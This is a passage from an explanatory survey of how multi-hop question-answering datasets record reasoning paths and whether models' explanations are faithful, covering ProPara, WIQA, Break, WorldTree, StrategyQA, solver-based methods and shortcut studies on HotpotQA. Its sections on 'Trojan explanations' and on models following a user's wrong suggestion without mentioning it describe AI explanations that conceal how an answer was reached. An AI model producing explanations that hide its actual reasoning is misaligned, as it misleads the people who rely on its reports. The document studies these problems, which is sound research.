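| Roots absorb water from soil | roots | sun | ? | – | – |
| The water flows to the leaf | leaf | sun | ? | – | – |
| Light and CO2 enter the leaf | leaf | leaf | leaf | – | – |
| They combine with the water into a mixture | – | – | – | leaf | – |
| Mixture forms sugar | – | – | – | – | leaf |

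Suppose the question is where the plant produces sugar. The last sentence does not mention a place, so the reader has to infer it. The ingredients were in the leaf, so the mixture was there too, and so the sugar is produced there. When Dalvi Mishra and colleagues asked BiDAF, a reading-comprehension program of the time, this question about a fuller version of the paragraph, it answered "glucose", which is not a place.

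The grid contains states but not the inferences that lead from one to the next. Many cells depend on the rule that things stay where they are until something moves them. This rule appears in neither the paragraph nor the grid, and Dalvi Mishra and colleagues had to hand-code it in one of their models, as a step that copies known locations forwards and backwards to fill gaps. The grid also covers only existence and location, though they note that it could include other properties, such as temperature.

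When five workers each filled in the locations for the same paragraph, their average pairwise agreement was only 0.67, even though a cell seems to be definitely true or false, since the water either is or isn't in the leaf after the second sentence. The workers may have disagreed partly because one place can contain another, so water in the leaf is also in the plant.

Other questions about processes ask what would happen if something were different. Sugawara and colleagues distinguish three levels of reading. For the story about the princess in the tower, their example of the highest level asks what would happen if her mother were not asleep. It belongs there because the reader has to imagine a different situation. They place multi-hop questions one level lower, because linking facts does not necessarily require a coherent picture of the whole text.

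Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *WIQA*, had crowd workers draw influence graphs for ProPara's paragraphs. Each node is a change, and each arrow has a plus sign if the first change promotes the second or a minus sign if it works against it. In the graph for a paragraph about beach erosion, storms make the wind blow harder, harder wind makes bigger waves, and bigger waves cause more erosion. A program turned the paths into 40,695 questions of the form "Does this change result in that one?", with the possible answers "correct", "opposite" and "no effect". If there is a path, the answer is the product of its signs. For storms and more erosion, that is

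(+) × (+) × (+) = +

so the answer is "correct". A lack of wind works against bigger waves, so its path to more erosion has one minus sign and the answer is "opposite". The gold explanation replaces the middle nodes with sentences from the paragraph and a direction, for example more of "Wind creates waves".

The graph's arrows have signs but no strengths. If a change promoted erosion by one route and hindered it by another, multiplying the signs along each route would give opposite answers, and the graph wouldn't show which effect was larger. It also doesn't show why bigger waves wear away more rock.

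A third of the questions have the answer "no effect" and no explanation, because there is no path to display. For instance, more wildfires do not lead to more erosion by the ocean. Tandon and colleagues made these questions by borrowing changes from other paragraphs, and occasionally a borrowed change did have an effect. To remove such errors from the test set, they had five workers answer each question and kept the 88% on which at least three agreed.

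People answered 96.3% of a sample of test questions correctly. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 73.8% after training on the dataset, and 62.4% when Tandon and colleagues withheld the paragraph in both training and testing. Always choosing the most common training answer scored 30.7%, so without the paragraph BERT evidently got many answers from general knowledge or patterns in the questions. WIQA did not require systems to explain their answers. A year later, *What-if I ask you to explain* (2020) explained the effects of such changes by inferring a structure of influences over the paragraph's sentences.

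A model can sometimes guess the answer to a question about instructions without being given the question or the instructions. Sahu, Sikka and Divakaran (2021), in *Towards Solving Multimodal Comprehension*, studied questions that ask for the missing step in a woodworking project, a decoration or a recipe. A model given only the four answer choices scored well above chance and did nearly as well as an established model that was also given the question and the instructions. One reason is that the titles of the first and last steps of recipes tend to contain words like "Ingredients" and "Enjoy", so a model can learn to prefer choices with those words.

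### Procedures that compute the answer

Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *BREAK It Down*, collected procedures in the second sense. Their dataset, Break, has 83,978 decompositions of questions from ten datasets about texts, images and databases. A decomposition is a numbered list of steps, each of which applies one of 13 operators, such as selecting, filtering, counting or comparing. For the question of how many states border Colorado, the steps are:

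1. Return Colorado
2. Return border states of #1
3. Return the number of #2

Workers saw only the question and needed no knowledge of Colorado to decompose it. They could use words from the question, 66 function words, and references such as "#1" to the results of earlier steps. The decomposition therefore contains neither the list of states nor the number. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) points out that Break has gold answers only for whole questions, not for the intermediate steps.

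A decomposition is correct if carrying out its steps would answer the question. Experts judged 97.4% of a sample of 500 decompositions to be correct. One that failed was for a question about private institutions founded after 1990. The worker listed the institutions founded after 1990 and, separately, all the private ones, then joined the two lists with a comma. The result would also include newer public institutions and older private ones. Each step is easy to follow, but the last one should have kept only the institutions on both lists.

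Designers decide how much counts as one step, so the number of steps in an explanation is a poor measure of how much reasoning a question needs. Break also has a coarser format, in which "the actress that played Pearl Gallagher on the TV sitcom Different Strokes" is a single step. The finer format would split it into selecting actresses and filtering them twice. Wolfson and colleagues merged such steps because long phrases in reading-comprehension questions often match long phrases in the text, and a model that handles each part separately has more chances to make a mistake.

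Break's plans omit the search for information, but they can make it easier. In HotpotQA's harder setting, Wolfson and colleagues searched Wikipedia with the whole question and found both necessary paragraphs for 31.6% of the bridge questions they tested. When they searched step by step, following human decompositions, they found both for 59.8%. This makes sense, since the question doesn't name the bridge entity, and a search can use the name only after the first step finds it.

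Wang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *R3*, also recorded what the operations work on. They annotated over 60,000 question-answer pairs from DROP, a dataset whose questions involve operations such as counting, sorting and subtraction. One passage describes an American football game, and the question is how many field goals over 40 yards the teams made. The program is

count(filter(over 40 yards, field goals))

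The annotator links "field goals" to the distances in the passage, which are 48, 29 and 41 yards. The filter compares each distance with 40 and keeps 48 and 41, so the count is 2.

Given the three distances, anyone can verify the filtering and counting. It is harder to verify that there were only three field goals, because the record shows only what the annotator found, and a reader would have to go through the whole passage again to see whether anything is missing. If the annotator had overlooked a fourth field goal of 52 yards, the answer would be wrong even though every line of the calculation was correct.

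Some operators have built-in knowledge that the program does not show. For a question about the percentage of people who were not white, the program has only the operator "cu" and the argument "white". If the passage gives 62% for white residents, the answer is 100 − 62 = 38, but the operator supplies the 100, which comes from knowing what a percentage is.

R3's annotators could see the answer, and their software drafted the calculation from the operations and numbers they chose. At least two of three validators had to accept each annotation. This is good evidence that a program leads to the right answer, but an annotator who already knows the answer is 2 can stop after finding two field goals that qualify, without checking the rest.

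### Steps that go beyond the text

School science questions usually depend on knowledge that the question doesn't contain. In *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) explained such questions with sets of short general facts, averaging 6.3 facts per set. Explanations in the second version of the dataset have between one and 16 facts, drawn from a store of about 9,000, according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021).

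One WorldTree question is what happens as the kinetic energy of water molecules increases, and the answer is that liquid water becomes water vapour. The central facts in the explanation give the science being tested, namely that temperature rises with the molecules' kinetic energy and that boiling turns a liquid into a gas by adding heat energy. Grounding facts, such as "water is a kind of liquid", connect these general facts to the example. Lexical glue, such as "to add means to increase", connects words. It is needed because every sentence in a WorldTree explanation must share a word with the question, the answer or another sentence. Thayaparan and colleagues list these three roles. Jansen and colleagues also include a fourth, background, for facts that are relevant but not strictly needed, such as that matter consists of molecules.

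The average of six facts depends on who the explanation is written for. A science teacher may only need to hear that bark is a protective covering to understand why thick bark helps a tree survive a forest fire. A pupil may also need to hear that thicker things resist damage better. A five-year-old may need to hear, in addition, that fire harms trees and that protecting something means preventing harm. Jansen and colleagues wrote for a reader slightly below the five-year-old's level. They considered going down to first principles, but that would have meant writing out too much unstated knowledge.

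The explanation still lacks the reasoning that combines the facts. Shared words connect "boiling" to "liquid" and "liquid" to "water", but there is no rule for what follows from all these sentences together. The explanation also doesn't show why the other three answer choices are wrong. The format excluded some reasoning too. About a fifth of the questions that Jansen and colleagues started with needed specialised knowledge, such as spatial or mathematical knowledge, that did not fit easily into the format.

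These facts are harder to test than a birth date. "Water is a kind of liquid" is true at room temperature but false of ice. One of the grounding facts is that water is a gas above 100 degrees Celsius, which holds at normal pressure but not in a pressure cooker. "To add means to increase" is roughly true of heat but useless as a definition. A sensible reader accepts these facts because they are good enough for this question. There is also no single answer to whether the set is complete, because a question can have many correct explanations at different depths. For the same reason, Jansen and colleagues found it difficult even to choose a measure of agreement between annotators, and they relied on four rounds of review instead.

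StrategyQA questions leave out a different kind of knowledge. A reader may know all the necessary facts and still have to work out which ones matter. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) compares "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", which spells out how to answer it, with "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which leaves the reader to think of comparing dates. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), which introduced the dataset, pairs each question with a decomposition similar to Break's, except that annotators may use words that are not in the question. For Aristotle, the steps could be to find when he lived, find when the laptop was invented, and check whether the periods overlap. The first two are retrieval steps and come with Wikipedia paragraphs as evidence, while the last is an operation that needs no evidence.

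The dataset has 2,780 questions, according to the Allen Institute for AI, and *Rethinking with Retrieval* reports an average of 2.93 steps per question in the training set. According to *LakeQA* (2026), annotators started from a concept and a target answer of yes or no, then wrote a question based on facts that Wikipedia supports but the question does not mention.

Each retrieval step and the comparison of dates are about as testable as a HotpotQA fact. The step from "the periods do not overlap" to "no" relies on knowing that people cannot use things invented after their death, which goes unrecorded because it is too obvious to write down. The larger omission is the choice of strategy. One could equally well reach "no" by arguing that laptops need electricity and ancient Greece had no supply of it. The decomposition shows a strategy that works, but not how someone might find it or how many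 others they would try first.

A language model's reasoning trace can include abandoned attempts, since the model writes it before the answer is settled. One sentence can also combine a lookup, a subtraction and an appeal to common sense without labeling them. Readers therefore have to decide what kind of claim each part makes before they can check the trace, whereas in Break and StrategyQA the annotators have already done this for them.

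### Semantic drift

An explanation is easier to get wrong when it needs more facts. Thayaparan and colleagues define semantic drift as the tendency to compose spurious chains of inference that lead to wrong conclusions, and they link it to the number of inference steps, or hops. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a sentence about Apple computers to determine whether apples are a kind of fruit. They wrote in 2018 that few methods could combine more than two facts before drift set in, while their explanations needed six.

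Errors compound along a chain of reasoning. Suppose each link has a 0.9 probability of being sound, independently of the others. The probability that every link is sound is then 0.9² = 0.81 for two links and 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, for six. The 0.9 is invented and real links are not independent, but a longer chain is still generally more likely to contain an unsound link.

The number of candidate chains also grows with their length. If every fact shares a word with 20 others, a program that starts from one fact has 20 ways to add a second, and up to 20⁵, or 3.2 million, ways to build a chain of six. Only a few of these chains will explain anything. A program that prefers chains with many shared words will often choose badly, because common words such as "animal" or "heat" connect facts that have little to do with each other. The explanation that sponges eat krill because whales eat krill went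 wrong after only two facts.

Dataset builders have tried to limit drift by showing models what good chains look like. Thayaparan and colleagues mention QASC, which marks valid chains, and the second version of WorldTree, which helps identify patterns that recur across explanations. Factoid questions are less prone to drift because a full name usually refers to one person, though two wrestlers called Bill Watts would cause the same confusion as apples the fruit and Apple the company.

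Checking each fact separately does not reveal drift, because the error is in how the facts are connected. "Apples grow on trees" and "Apple makes computers" are both true, but connecting them through the shared word treats the fruit and the company as the same thing, which is a failure of referential equality. WorldTree's links record only that two sentences share a word, so they don't show whether the word refers to the same thing in both.

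## Can a model be built so that its answer must come from the path it shows?

The imagined model that prints two borrowed sentences about the Watts family is possible because nothing in its design connects the sentences to the date. Engineers can try to rule out such a model by controlling what reaches the part of the system that produces the answer. If that part receives only the path, it has to compute the answer from the path. The common designs go different distances towards this:

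| Design | How information flows | What the answer can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, explanation after | A model reads the question and text and answers. A second step explains that answer. | The question and text. The explanation comes too late to matter. |
| Joint production | One network reads the question and text and produces both an answer and an explanation. | The question and text. The two outputs share a network, but perhaps not their reasons. |
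| Selection, then prediction | A selector reads everything and passes on a few words or sentences. A predictor answers without the rest of the text. | The selected text, and anything the choice of that text gives away. |
| Program, then execution | A model reads the question and writes a program. An interpreter runs it. | The program. |
| Trace, then answer | A language model writes a trace, then answers with the question, text and trace all in view. | Anything in the question, text or trace. |

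The model that Yang and colleagues trained on HotpotQA has a joint design, and a reasoning model that writes a trace has the last one. Researchers often call a pipeline "faithful by construction" if it closes every other route to the answer. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg write selection followed by prediction as

m(x) = p(s(x) ⊙ x)

Here *x* is the input, and *s*(*x*) is a mask with a 1 for each word the selector keeps and a 0 for every other word. The symbol ⊙ means that the words marked 0 are blanked out before the input reaches the predictor *p*, so the highlight is an accurate record of what the predictor read.

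That is guaranteed, but the guarantee doesn't cover how the predictor used those words. Given the two Watts sentences, the predictor could still take the birth-date shortcut.

### A selector that has already decided

Jacovi and Goldberg's main objection is that the selector, which has access to the whole input, may compute the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it could highlight the beginning of a film review when the review is positive and the end when it is negative, and the predictor could infer the answer from the position. If engineers train the two parts together and reward only correct answers, such a code can develop without anyone planning it, because it receives the same reward as any other solution that gives correct answers. Jacovi and Goldberg call the result a Trojan explanation because it carries information in a way that its readers don't expect.

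To see whether this could happen in practice, they trained a separate classifier to predict the decisions of three existing systems from the mask alone, without the text. For film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, the classifier was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another. For news articles in four categories, where guessing gives 25%, it was right between 35% and 42% of the time. They also counted punctuation marks and capital letters and measured the length of the highlight. These measures predicted the decisions somewhat better when taken from the highlighted text than from the full text.

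Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictors used such signals. If people who dislike a film tend to put their verdict at the end, the correlation could appear even with a selector that wasn't signaling the answer, because it would highlight the end of negative reviews more often. But the results show that the masks contained information about the answers, and nothing in the design stopped a predictor from using it.

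A selector can also mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting, "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and classifies this one as negative on that basis. But it has also learned to imitate human highlights, and people would not highlight "Iran" as a reason, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative". The path accurately shows what the predictor used, but not that the selector based its decision on "Iran".

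These pipelines also tend to be less accurate than models that read everything. On MultiRC, the reading-comprehension dataset with sentence highlights, the error rate was 31% higher for one system and 75% higher for another, relative to a similar model with the full text. A third system had no loss. (The underlying networks differ, so these figures don't rank the systems.)

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor first answers from the full text and the selector then looks for a highlight from which the same predictor gives the same answer. This does not reduce accuracy, because the highlight plays no part in the decision. The method guarantees that the highlight is enough for the predictor to reach its answer, but they can no longer claim that the answer came from it.

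### Explanations in the model's own words

For commonsense questions, the explanation usually has to be free text. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested whether a pipeline still works with such explanations. They trained one copy of T5, a language model, in its 220-million-parameter version, to write an explanation from the question. They trained a second copy to answer from the explanation and the answer choices, without the question. For comparison, they trained a single T5 to produce both an answer and an explanation.

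One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. The second copy has to choose without knowing whether the question was about the people or the hamburger.

Even with human explanations, leaving out the question lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 84.8% on the first version of CoS-E and from 80.8% to 68.6% on the second. Rajani and colleagues had found a similar gap on the first version. On e-SNLI, the gap was only about one point, and Wiegreffe and colleagues think this is because annotators had instructions to write self-contained explanations.

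Accuracy fell much more when the first copy of T5 wrote the explanations. On the first version of CoS-E, which has three choices per question, the second copy's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 53.5%. With the joint model's explanations instead, it was 62.0%. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that it is strange to write an explanation before deciding what to explain. The first copy has to implicitly predict the answer, and nobody trained it to do that well. An explanation that argues for one choice presupposes that choice, so the hidden decision that Jacovi and Goldberg worry about may be hard to avoid in a free-text pipeline.

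The joint model did better, but its design doesn't guarantee that its answer and explanation are connected, because a large network could learn to answer and to imitate human explanations as two separate skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore tested whether the two outputs were at least associated. First, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words, to see if the answer and explanation would get worse together. In the hamburger example, the model kept answering "have fun" with a sensible explanation until the noise reached a variance of 20, when its answer changed and its explanation became "a hamburger is a hamburger". Next, they masked the words that most influenced the answer, retrained the model and checked whether this hurt its explanations more than masking random words did. They also ran the reverse test, masking the words that most influenced the explanation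 and checking the effect on the answers.

The joint models passed both tests on all three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this property as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Noise that makes a question unreadable would presumably ruin both outputs even if the network computed them by unrelated processes.

### Modules that did not do what their names said

In a neural module network, a parser turns a question or statement into a program, and each operation in the program is a small trainable network called a module. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked whether such modules do what their names suggest. They used DROP and also NLVR2, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images. For the sentence "All the dogs are black",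 the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The module "find" should locate all the dogs, and "filter" should keep the black ones. In the paper's example, the network correctly answered that the sentence was false, but "find" missed one of the dogs because it was also doing some of the filtering. Training had rewarded only the final answer, so nothing made each module perform only its intended function.

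To measure this on NLVR2, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should output in 536 examples. A separate detector proposed boxes in each image, and the modules gave each box a probability. Subramanian and colleagues counted a proposed box as correct if the module gave it a probability above 0.5 and its overlap with an expert's box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together. They then calculated precision, recall and F1. They supplied correct programs, derived from Break's decompositions, so that parsing errors would not affect the score. The detector's boxes don't always fit the experts' boxes, which limits the best possible F1 to 0.89.

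| Network | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness of modules (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7 | – |
| Modules, flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Modules, counter that only adds probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Modules, restricted counter | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter, isolated words | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Restricted counter, extra supervision | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Restricted counter, both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

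The flexible counter has access to the visual features of the boxes, so it can do the finding and filtering itself. In one case, it returned the correct count of three although the probabilities from "find" were meaningless. A counter that only adds up probabilities can't do this, so training on its errors improves the earlier modules. But it counts overlapping boxes twice and would count 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. The restricted counter, which has fewer than 300 parameters, learns to ignore overlaps and unlikely boxes but has no access to the visual features.

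Isolating the words solved a different problem. In modern language networks, the representation of each word also contains information about its neighbours. When a sentence mentioned llamas and eating, "find[llamas]" selected no llamas, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. When Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the other words, the module found the llamas. For the extra supervision, they trained "find" and "filter" in advance on another dataset with labelled objects.

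Together these changes raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. That's a good trade-off for someone who needs to find the source of an error, but 0.47 is only about half the maximum possible score. Faithfulness also varied greatly by object, with scores of 0.71 for finding dogs and 0.05 for finding safety pins, so the same program could describe the computation fairly well for one sentence and wrongly for another.

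For 215 DROP questions, Subramanian and colleagues marked the stretches of text that each module should select. For each stretch, they took the total probability that the module gave to the words in it, then added up the negative logarithms of these totals. Lower scores are better, but even a perfect module can score above zero. If it divides its probability equally among three touchdowns, it scores 3 × ln 3, or about 3.3. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same questions.

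Supervising the modules that find numbers and dates, using labels from simple rules, improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) and raised answer F1 slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. When the researchers removed the modules for sorting and comparing, the "find" module had to pick out, for example, the longest touchdown by itself instead of finding all the touchdowns, and the faithfulness score worsened to 8.4. In another version, trained without correct programs, they added a module that could extract an answer without intermediate steps. This raised answer F1 from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the faithfulness score from 6.9 to 9.5.

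More faithful modules improved generalisation to unfamiliar questions on one dataset but not on another. Subramanian and colleagues trained a DROP model on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised its F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. On NLVR2, they found no such benefit, and the least faithful network tended to generalise best.

### Letting ordinary software execute the steps

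Replacing neural modules with ordinary software removes the doubt about what each operation does, because an addition in Python always adds. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model translated a question into a program with English comments. A solver, such as a Python interpreter, then ran the program to produce the answer.

In one example story, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent turns up. The question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The model writes that Vincent is Dorothy's son and that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. The solver then applies its rule that a daughter's son is a grandson and returns "grandson".

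With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, this method beat an ordinary reasoning trace on most of ten datasets. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 72.3% on school mathematics problems and from 48.5% to 58.9% on family relations. On StrategyQA, it fell from 72.5% to 63.0%, slightly below the 63.9% that Codex scored with no reasoning. For questions that Codex answered correctly only with the ordinary trace, Lyu and colleagues attributed 29% of the new method's errors to syntax, probably because Codex had seen little of Datalog, the logic language it had to write. They also point out that the hard part of many StrategyQA questions is recalling facts, which a solver can't help with.

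When Lyu and colleagues had Codex predict the result of its own program instead of running it, accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 50.8 points. This is useful evidence against an encoded answer, because a model that can't work out what its program returns can hardly have chosen the program to fit an answer it already had. The argument is weaker for yes-or-no questions, and weaker still for newer models that can solve such problems without a solver.

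Lyu and colleagues state that only the execution of the program is faithful by construction. How the model gets from the question to the program remains opaque, and on knowledge questions it does much of the reasoning in that step. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model recalls the densities of pears and water and writes them into the program, and the solver only combines them. When asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model reached the correct answer through the claim that Pakistan includes Pakistan, Afghanistan and India. Human raters judged only two thirds of the StrategyQA chains with correct answers to be fully correct. In addition, nothing in the main experiments forces the English comments to match the code, so readers who skip the code may misunderstand what the program does.

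The Watts question shows what execution adds and what it leaves out. A translator might write these two facts:

father(erik_watts, bill_watts)

born(william_watts_jr, 5 May 1939)

A solver asked for the birth date of Erik's father would find nothing, because "bill_watts" and "william_watts_jr" are different symbols. Someone has to add that they are the same man, a step the two supporting sentences leave out. If the translator instead writes "bill_watts" in both lines, the solver returns the date, but the step is hidden again, this time in the translation.

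### Where solver-based systems stand

The weakness that Lyu and colleagues described in 2023 is still the main one. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an interpreter will faithfully execute a wrong program, so translation errors go unchecked. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives examples of errors in translation into formal logic that can produce a wrong verdict. A model may leave out "for all", invent a premise, or write "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which a solver treats as two unrelated relations.

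*Logic-LM* (2023), an early system of this kind, claims guaranteed faithfulness as long as the problem is formulated correctly. Strictly, faithfulness doesn't depend on that condition, because even a program that misstates the problem accurately shows how the system got its answer. The formulation has to be correct for the system to answer the question the user asked.

Translation works well when the text is already close to logic. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) includes a puzzle with sentences such as "Every dumpus is not red" and "Stella is a dumpus", each of which corresponds to one formula. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) reports high translation accuracy on artificial datasets like this but much lower accuracy on FOLIO and AR-LSAT, whose wording is more varied and whose logical structure is often implicit. Most reading-comprehension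 passages are surely more like those in FOLIO and AR-LSAT.

Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *Draft-and-Prune* that earlier work had mostly dealt with programs that fail to run, and that programs with the wrong meaning remain a major bottleneck. Stronger solvers won't fix this problem. To address it, they have a model draft several plans in ordinary language, write programs based on them and verify the results. With solvers doing all the deduction, the method scored 78.4% on AR-LSAT with GPT-4 and 78.0% with GPT-4o, significantly better than the strongest earlier solver-based systems. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what a reasoning model of 2026 would achieve, with or without a solver.

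Other repairs include splitting complex sentences before translating them into logic, and translating the logic back into English and then into logic again to see whether it stays the same. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes both, and its own method chooses the most suitable formal language for each problem. Translating back and forth can catch a lost "for all", but it would probably miss a false assumption that survives translation in both directions, such as using one symbol for two men called Bill Watts.

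Some newer methods separate translating from solving less strictly. *From Hypothesis to Premises* translates only the passages where the model is confident and leaves ambiguous ones in ordinary language. A solver can't execute the ambiguous passages, so the guarantee is missing where a reader would most want it. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (2025) has the model write a formal version of the question and then solve it itself. The output looks like a program, but no interpreter runs it, so it is an ordinary reasoning trace that includes symbols.

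A similar problem exists in mathematics, where the formal steps are proofs that a program can check. Mathematicians judged models' informal proofs for the algebra problems in *FATE* (2025) separately from the formal ones. The paper reports a significant gap in correctness between the two. A model's failure to produce a valid formal path is therefore not good evidence that its informal reasoning was wrong.

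### Answering the parts in isolation

When no formal language fits a question, a designer can still limit what the model sees at each step. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares an ordinary trace with two kinds of decomposition, using an assistant with the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. In the simpler kind, the model writes subquestions and answers them one after another in a single text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other subquestions.

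Factored decomposition starts with a list of subquestions, some of which refer to the answers of others. For the Watts question, these might be "Who is Erik Watts's father?" and "When was that person born?" The model answers each subquestion in isolation, putting the name from the first answer into the second question. When it has enough information, it receives the original question again with all the subquestions and their answers, and gives its final answer.

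Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested 300 questions from each of four datasets, including StrategyQA and the yes-or-no questions in HotpotQA. They inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see how much the answers depended on it. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer, to see whether the model would follow the suggestion without mentioning it.

| | Ordinary trace | Decomposition in one text | Factored decomposition |
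|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all datasets (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Accuracy, HotpotQA (%) | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition was the most faithful on both measures. It lowered accuracy by about four points, though it still beat the 79.7% that the model scored with worked examples but no reasoning. With decomposition in one text, answers depended more on the written steps than they did with an ordinary trace, but a wrong suggestion did more damage, perhaps because the suggestion also influenced the steps. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank this method above the ordinary trace by averaging their measures, but don't claim the measures are equally important. A different bias, worked examples whose correct answer was always "A",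 had little effect on any of the three methods.

A fresh context helps because a model that sees only "When was Bill Watts born?" cannot be swayed by a suggestion attached to the original question. But the model still sees the original question when it writes the subquestions and when it combines the answers, which is presumably why factored decomposition still lost 9.2 points. Isolation also causes errors. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without its context, failed to get an answer, and asked it again.

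These results come from one 2023 model, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure whether training a model to decompose questions would remove the loss of accuracy. They also found cases where the subanswers supported more than one choice. The model could still pick the right one, but its path did not show why it had rejected the others.

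## Does a path that matches the human one show that the model reasoned that way?

A system that answers the Watts question with 5 May 1939 and selects both gold sentences gets full marks on HotpotQA, but this doesn't show that it reasoned as the question's author intended. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) describes multi-step reasoning as reaching at least one intermediate conclusion that is a necessary premise for the next. Here, the intermediate conclusion is that the father is Bill Watts.

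The inference is safe only if there is no easier way to get both the answer and the sentences right. The imaginary model with the birth-date shortcut had an easier way. From 2019, researchers looked for such shortcuts in real data, mostly in HotpotQA. They first built models that cannot connect one fact to another and measured their scores.

### Models that cannot combine facts

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that reads the question with one paragraph at a time. For each of the ten paragraphs, it proposes an answer and estimates how likely it is that the paragraph contains no answer. It then returns the proposal from the paragraph where that estimate is lowest. No information passes between paragraphs, so the model can't find a name in one and look it up in another. It still had an answer F1 of 67.1 out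 of 100, while the best published system they listed had 69.8. (The two figures come from different parts of the dataset, so the comparison is approximate.)

One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve protects. The intended route goes from the reserve to the bonobo, then to its old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can answer without using the reserve. The model can often answer from only part of the question. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, the model's F1 fell only to 52.1.

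People can use these shortcuts too. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions without the paragraph that leads to the bridge entity, and their F1 was 82.1. Another group, which had all ten paragraphs, scored 87.4. Min and colleagues then went through 100 bridge questions by hand to see why one hop was so often enough:

| Finding | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The question needs both hops | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught? (The distractors mention other universities.) | 27% |
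| The distractors are too weak | Which government post did the actress who played a certain film role hold? (Only one actress in the text held one.) | 35% |
| Part of the question is redundant | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? (It had one founder.) | 26% |
| One sentence contains everything | When did the band Poison release a certain album? | 8% |

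The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. Better distractors could repair only the 35% in the second row.

Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. On those that clearly require both facts, such as which of two writers was born first, the single-paragraph model did little better than chance. So Yang and colleagues' precaution of asking for yes-or-no answers seems to have been sensible, but only about a fifth of HotpotQA's questions are comparisons.

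Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scores each sentence separately and picks the one most likely to contain the answer. The better of two versions picked a sentence with the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA's questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. One of the questions is which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. The sentence that names Delhi also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so a program can find it by matching words without learning the company's name. The 57.2% is a generous estimate of how often a model can answer questions this way, because finding the right sentence is easier than extracting the answer from it, and some sentences contain several plausible answers.

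A model may be able to answer multiple-choice questions without reading the text. WikiHop, another multi-hop dataset, supplies a list of candidate answers with each question. Chen and Durrett trained a model on only the questions and candidates, and it answered 59.7% of the questions correctly. Published systems that also read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. Many candidates are the wrong type of answer for the question. If the question asks for someone's employer and only one candidate is an organisation, the model can choose it without reading the documents.

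### Documents that mislead a shortcut

This shows that a model could do well on these datasets without combining facts, but not that the models people were using did so. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) tested this by changing the text so that the shortcut leads to two answers while the intended reasoning still leads to one.

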